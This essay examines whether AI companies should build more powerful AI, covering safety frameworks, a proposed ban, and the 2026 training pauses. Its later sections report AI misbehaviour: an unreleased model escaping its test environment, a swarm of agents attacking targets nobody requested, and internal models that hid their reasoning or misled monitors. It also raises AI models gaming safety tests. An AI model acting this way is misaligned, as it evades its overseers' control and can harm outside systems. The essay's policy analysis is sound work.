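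Even in a good record, a lack of refusals can mean either that the company approves everything or that its employees have learned which ideas are not worth proposing. To tell which, an auditor would need to ask staff about ideas they dropped before the formal review and look at a few approved products that came close to refusal.

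## Whether to build more powerful AI

A general AI model has no single purpose to judge, so "should we build this?" becomes a question of whether anyone should build AI more capable than today's, perhaps AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. The question of how to build it is about safeguards, such as filters against misuse, protection against theft, and training meant to keep the model from acting against people's wishes. Leading AI companies address both questions mainly in documents called safety frameworks.

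### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company names a dangerous capability and commits to specific safeguards for any model that reaches it. In the strictest version, the company also promises to pause if it cannot provide those safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

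The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include programs that screen for dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the screening, and security against theft of the model.

Suppose a company has promised to pause until the screening is ready. If it expects a model to cross this threshold in March and the screening to be ready in June, it expects to wait three months. But if the engineers never get the screening to work, the same promise means the company never builds the model.

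This allows refusal only when safeguards are missing. It does not cover the objection that no company should have such a powerful system, however well guarded. NIST's advice to stop "until risks can be sufficiently managed" has the same limit.

### What happened to the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, separating the steps it would take regardless of its competitors from those it recommended for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and that an executive thought unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

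Anthropic (2026) also explained the change by saying that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards planned for more powerful models. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of protection against theft "currently not possible".

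Anthropic was open about this, and pointed out that it could have kept the old structure by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily. But the pledge mattered most in the situation the company now foresaw, where a model needs safeguards that nobody can supply. A promise does little to make a company ask whether to build a model if the company can rewrite the promise before it has to keep it. Anthropic lists better safeguards and similar frameworks at other companies as the old policy's successes, but no model that it decided not to build.

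The July version still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it does at least as well. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause. This weaker wording covers a close race against careless rivals, which is probably the most worrying case.

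One requirement comes closer to addressing whether to build more powerful AI. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks, and why. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies would impose similar risks, the board and an oversight trust must also approve. Anthropic therefore has to consider whether to go ahead, but the people who do so are mostly those whose company depends on the answer.

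OpenAI's framework led to a similar result. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for Astra's release.

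### Can careful building settle the question?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls wondering early on whether to work on AI at all. People imagined that building it carried a fixed chance of disaster, like rolling dice. Amodei decided that the size of the risk depended on what developers and governments did, so the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". He argues that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a careful company can push others to be careful too. He rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

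The first step of this argument is sound, and it supports the coexistence claim. Nobody can judge whether a system is too dangerous without knowing how its developers will build it. Their choices affect the risk, but that doesn't show that any available choice would make it small. Building a system carefully is safer than building it carelessly, but it may still be wrong to build it at all.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic conclusion without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects, so the disagreement is about more powerful systems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. On that view,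 work on safeguards is worthwhile, but for now more powerful AI should not be built.

Amodei's promise to stop would also be more convincing if the essay described what evidence would count as a reason to stop and who would judge it. Such evidence may be hard to get because, as Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy, AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. If so, passing those tests would be a poor reason to continue.

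In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. But in a passage of the November essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes that the government should be able to block the training and release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. This would give someone outside the company the power to refuse, as drug regulators have.

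### Artificial general intelligence as a goal

Some researchers question the pursuit of more powerful AI for reasons other than safety. In a 2025 position paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues argued that researchers should stop treating artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the field's "north-star goal". The term usually refers to AI that can match human beings across most mental tasks, but people disagree about what it means. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the shared label creates an illusion of agreement. They also argue that it lets researchers postpone deciding what they want to achieve, because a general system is supposed to be good for everything. They call this postponement "generality debt".

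They want researchers to set specific engineering and social goals, pursue several worthwhile ones at once, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. A lab could still train a large model under this approach, but it would have to explain the model's purpose. Better safeguards would not answer their objection, because even a perfectly safe AGI could be the wrong goal for a whole field.

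Amodei sees the generality as the source of the benefits. He trained as a biologist and moved into AI because he expected it to become the most effective way to speed up medical research. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which preceded the one above, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

General-purpose AI has already produced results that nobody could have planned to get from a specialised tool. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years. This is a good reason not to insist that every purpose be known in advance, but a weaker reason to build AI that surpasses people at everything. For a stated goal, such as finding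 new drugs, one can still ask what a more general system would add to a specialised one, and whether that is worth the extra risk.

### Calls for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably.

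The proposed ban is conditional too, but it reverses the burden of proof. A company with a safety framework goes ahead unless it finds a danger it cannot guard against. Under the ban, nobody would go ahead until other people were satisfied. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was with Anthropic's biology tests, because a company can then add safeguards and continue, while the ban would make it wait. The ban also requires public support, which Anthropic's framework does not, so the public could refuse a system that scientists considered safe.

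In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November the magazine Reason objected that it would criminalise today's AI. Whether or not that is right, a ban has to define what it forbids, so its supporters face the same problem with vague terms that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find in the pursuit of AGI. A law would, however, bind all American developers at once.

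In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not call for a ban.

### Delaying, withholding and not building

Companies held back in 2026 by delaying models they still intended to build or by withholding completed models from the public, neither of which is a decision not to build.

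In August OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that Astra might reach the critical threshold. Amodei's September essay describes the incident as a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

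On 24 November, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

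The article relies on anonymous sources and uses "many" without giving a number, so it cannot show how common these views are. But it is good evidence that people at these companies still ask whether to build more powerful AI, despite the work on safeguards. Failures of control seem to have made the question more urgent, as defenders of mitigation would expect. Less encouragingly, several employees feared that the executives, who make the decision, would put profit before safety.

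OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports that point, because unreleased models carried it out. Withholding a model keeps customers from misusing it, but the company can still lose control of the model or use it to build a stronger one.

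Six days later, Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and its protection against theft. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described an experimental 14-day waiting period before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to improve later ones.

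| Event | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Non-development | Proposed by outsiders |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training efforts, August 2026 | Delay | Carried out |
| Anthropic halts some reinforcement learning, by early September 2026 | Delay | Carried out |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Non-development | Introduced in Congress |
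| Anthropic postpones pretraining, November 2026 | Delay | In progress |
| Anthropic pauses general release, November 2026 | Withholding | In progress |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | Delay of one internal use | Promised |

None of the companies decided against building more powerful AI. Amodei had written in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". But Anthropic will extend its postponement if safety progress falls short by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

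### How much time the delay buys

Anthropic is postponing one training run while the rest of its research continues. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says the group's model suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

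The same group expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait. It estimates that if Anthropic kept up the wait while AI progress accelerated, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Because Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, their result does not independently support Lifland's.

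These figures measure how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, not what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks of security work may be useful even if the rest of the field hardly slows down. Since the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, it is mainly a form of mitigation. It is unusually early mitigation, because Anthropic applied a higher standard before training the model instead of just before releasing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly proposes requiring companies to document their safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

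Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Checking this would require the original schedule, which the independent evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to see. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic chose to hold itself to a higher standard. Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, although other news may have contributed.

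Some critics think slowing AI development is inadequate, however long the delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, Amodei offers to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. The comparison assumes that the edge is close and that driving on will not make it easier to see. Amodei disputes the second assumption, arguing that researchers can learn far more about alignment from today's models than they could from those of 2023. But they can study today's models without training stronger ones, so his argument supports using the delay for that research more than it supports ending the delay in January.
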